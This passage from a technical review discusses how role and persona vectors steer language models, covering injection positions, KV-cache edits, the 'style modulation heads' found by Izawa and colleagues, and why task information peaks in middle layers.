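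### One token, every token or only the answer

Xu didn't compare ways of injecting a role vector, but these results suggest that adding a vector only at the last prompt token should be enough when the answer is a single word, as in most tests of function vectors. A role vector added this way would change the cached keys and values at only one position, while a role prompt leaves keys and values at dozens of positions.

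Sampedro Mazon and colleagues add the vector at every generated token. Each steered token leaves keys and values that later tokens can attend to, so information about the role accumulates as the answer grows. But the vector is the same at every step, and the prompt still contains no description of the role. A role prompt lets the model draw on different parts of a description as needed, such as a lawyer's habit of anticipating opposing arguments. This may be one reason the role prompt did so much better than the vector on questions from the role's own field.

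Potertì and colleagues also add the vector to the prompt's tokens, which changes the cached keys and values of the question. This is closer to a role prompt in how many tokens it affects, but it still adds the same vector to each one. For traits, Heyman and Vandeputte found that steering the question as well as the answer made little difference.

A researcher can also edit the cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the keys and values of one token at every layer, once, after the model has processed the prompt. The model then generates its answer normally, and the edit affects new tokens as they attend to that position. The paper argues that when a vector is added at every step, its effects can compound across layers and tokens, making the result sensitive to the steering strength. It argues that a single edit avoids this problem. It is less clear whether a single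 edit could encode a detailed role, since Xu achieved little by changing one position.

The same reasoning applies to ablation. Removing a role direction at one token while the role prompt is in place doesn't show whether the model relies on that direction, because other tokens can supply the same information. A fair test has to remove it at many positions, but this also removes more of any other information encoded along that direction.

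### Three heads that control style

If attention carries the role from the prompt to the answer, some heads may carry most of it. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for such heads in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a character who expects to fail. Most of these are traits, so they used the persona-vector method, with prompts that elicit each trait and prompts that suppress it.

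They first computed a persona vector at every layer and compared the directions. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually at first, then shifted sharply after the attention heads of one layer added their output (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama). It then stayed nearly the same to the end of the model. Steering the output of individual layers confirmed that these attention layers had by far the largest effect, except that hallucination in Qwen responded most at layer 19.

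The researchers then scored each head in the layer by taking the dot product of its contribution with the layer's whole attention vector for the trait:

score = (head's contribution) · (sum of all heads' contributions)

If three heads contribute (3, 2), (1, 2) and (0, −1), their sum is (4, 3). Each head's score is its dot product with that sum. The scores are 18, 10 and −3, so the first head contributes most and the third pushes slightly the other way. The scores add up to 25, the squared length of the sum.

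In each model, the same three attention heads scored highly for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues call these style modulation heads. Adding a head's share of the persona vector to its output strengthened the trait, although the most effective head varied by trait.

An ablation experiment in Qwen set heads' outputs to zero while a prompt told the model to show the trait, starting with the high-scoring heads in layer 20 and continuing to those in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply, while removing random heads had no such effect. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. These results support the claim that the heads are needed for the persona and not for general ability. But because the ablation went beyond the three heads in layer 20, it doesn't show that those three control personas on their own.

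Steering only the three heads usually shifts a trait further than adding the vector to the residual stream, while keeping the text coherent. For each method, the researchers calculated the average trait score it could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. When they steered Qwen towards humour, the score was 17.8 with the vector added to the residual stream after the MLP, 29.6 with it added after the attention heads, and 60.7 with only the three heads steered. They steered towards and away from each of the six personas, and steering the heads worked best in 11 of the 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of the 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were attempts to make it more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For hallucination, adding the vector to the residual stream after the attention heads reached 56.3, while steering the heads reached 38.5.

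Izawa and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced noise. A vector taken from the whole residual stream includes much that is unrelated to the trait, so one taken from three heads should include less of it, as with function vectors.

The experiments also show that multiple-choice exam scores are a poor measure of the damage steering does. In most cases, MMLU accuracy changed by less than half a per cent even at strengths that made the model's written answers incoherent, so a role vector may spoil ordinary answers without affecting these scores.

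None of the six personas is an occupation, so these heads may affect a model's tone without affecting what it notices in a contract when playing a lawyer. The heads are also less concentrated in larger models. Izawa and colleagues found them in several layers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### Are these the function-vector heads?

Task heads and trait heads are each a small share of the model's attention heads. Three of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B are trait heads, and researchers usually select 20 heads for a function vector in a model of that size. Each set of heads serves many tasks or many traits, and only its output changes from one to the next.

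The selection methods are very different, however. Researchers select function-vector heads by how much they raise the probability of the right answer at the last token of a prompt. Izawa and colleagues choose heads by the direction of their output, averaged over a whole answer, and test the heads' effect afterwards. They discuss how these heads differ from induction and copying heads, but there seems to be no published test of whether the heads overlap with function-vector heads.

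Such a test would be easy in Llama 3.1 8B, where Davidson and colleagues have already ranked heads for examples and for instructions. One could then remove each group and measure task accuracy and trait scores. Ablating the style heads left MMLU scores stable, which hints that these heads aren't essential for tasks, but MMLU doesn't measure how well a model infers a task from examples. The instruction heads are the more interesting comparison because a role prompt is an instruction.

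### Why the middle layers?

Steering tends to work best near the middle layers of the model, and function vectors lose their effect when inserted late. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) measured where information about the task is clearest. They used 12 word tasks from the original function-vector study, such as antonyms and English to French, and computed a task vector for each by averaging a model's states on prompts with 20 examples of the task. They then measured how much of the variation in the model's states on new prompts lay in the space spanned by the 12 vectors.

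They did this in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The share rose through the early layers, peaked between 41 and 71 per cent of the way through the model, and fell towards the output. For ordinary prose, it was close to zero in 11 of the models. In Gemma 3 4B, it was 38 per cent for prose and 70 per cent for the tasks, so part of what was measured there was common to any text. At the peak layer of all 12 models, they could also tell which of five tasks a prompt demonstrated. Their accuracy was about chance after one example, at least 97 per cent after four, and 100 per cent after all 20.

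The peak was at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 13 in Llama 3.1 8B. The style heads are at layers 20 and 14 of the instruction-trained versions, and Sampedro Mazon and colleagues chose layers 19 to 21 and layer 12 for their role vectors. The studies used different methods and arrived at almost the same depths, though they may number layers slightly differently. Tasks and roles may therefore pass through the same stage of processing, even if different heads carry them.

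Yan and colleagues suggest that early layers gather information from the context, middle layers hold a summary of the task, and the last layers convert this summary into a prediction of the next token. The evidence for the last step comes mainly from transformers with 6 to 16 layers that they trained on artificial sequences, and they call the explanation tentative.

One of these small models learned to predict Markov chains, in which the next state depends on both the chain and the current state. The interaction between chain and current state, defined as it was for role and task, accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation explained by the two in the first of six layers and 51 per cent in the last. Another model learned to predict rolls of biased dice, where the next roll depends on the die but not on the previous roll, and the interaction never exceeded 1.3 per cent. These results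 fit the explanation well, since the interaction grew when the prediction required it.

The same process could explain why Xu's sums fail in later layers. In the middle of the model, "write like Yoda" and "write a haiku" can be separate parts of the state. Near the output, the state has to determine a particular first word, and the first word of a haiku by Yoda isn't the sum of the first word of Yoda's advice and the first word of someone else's haiku. A function vector inserted at that stage adds a description of the task, but few layers remain to turn it into a word.

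Persona information can appear much earlier than the middle layers. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 first-person statements typical of one persona, such as a psychopath or someone interested in science, and recorded its state just before it would write another. They expressed this state as a mixture of three persona vectors. The weight on the right persona rose from a third with no statements to about 0.95 with 128. This worked at layer 6 in Llama and at layer 1 in Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers combined statements from two personas, the weights closely followed each persona's share of the statements.

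Yan and colleagues argue that recognising a persona from such a list requires only a rough average of the statements, which a single attention layer can compute. They didn't steer with these vectors, so their result shows where the persona is readable but not where adding a vector would change the answer. In a version with yes-or-no questions, they also saw signs of the late conversion in Llama itself. At layer 12, the states for different questions moved towards the same persona, but at layer 32 they had split into two groups according to whether the next word should be "Yes" or "No".

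Persona representations may differ most in later layers, according to a 2025 study by Cintas and colleagues cited in *Many Are My Names*. By then the activations also reflect the words each persona is about to use, which makes the personas easy to tell apart. But a vector added this late has few layers left in which to change the answer.
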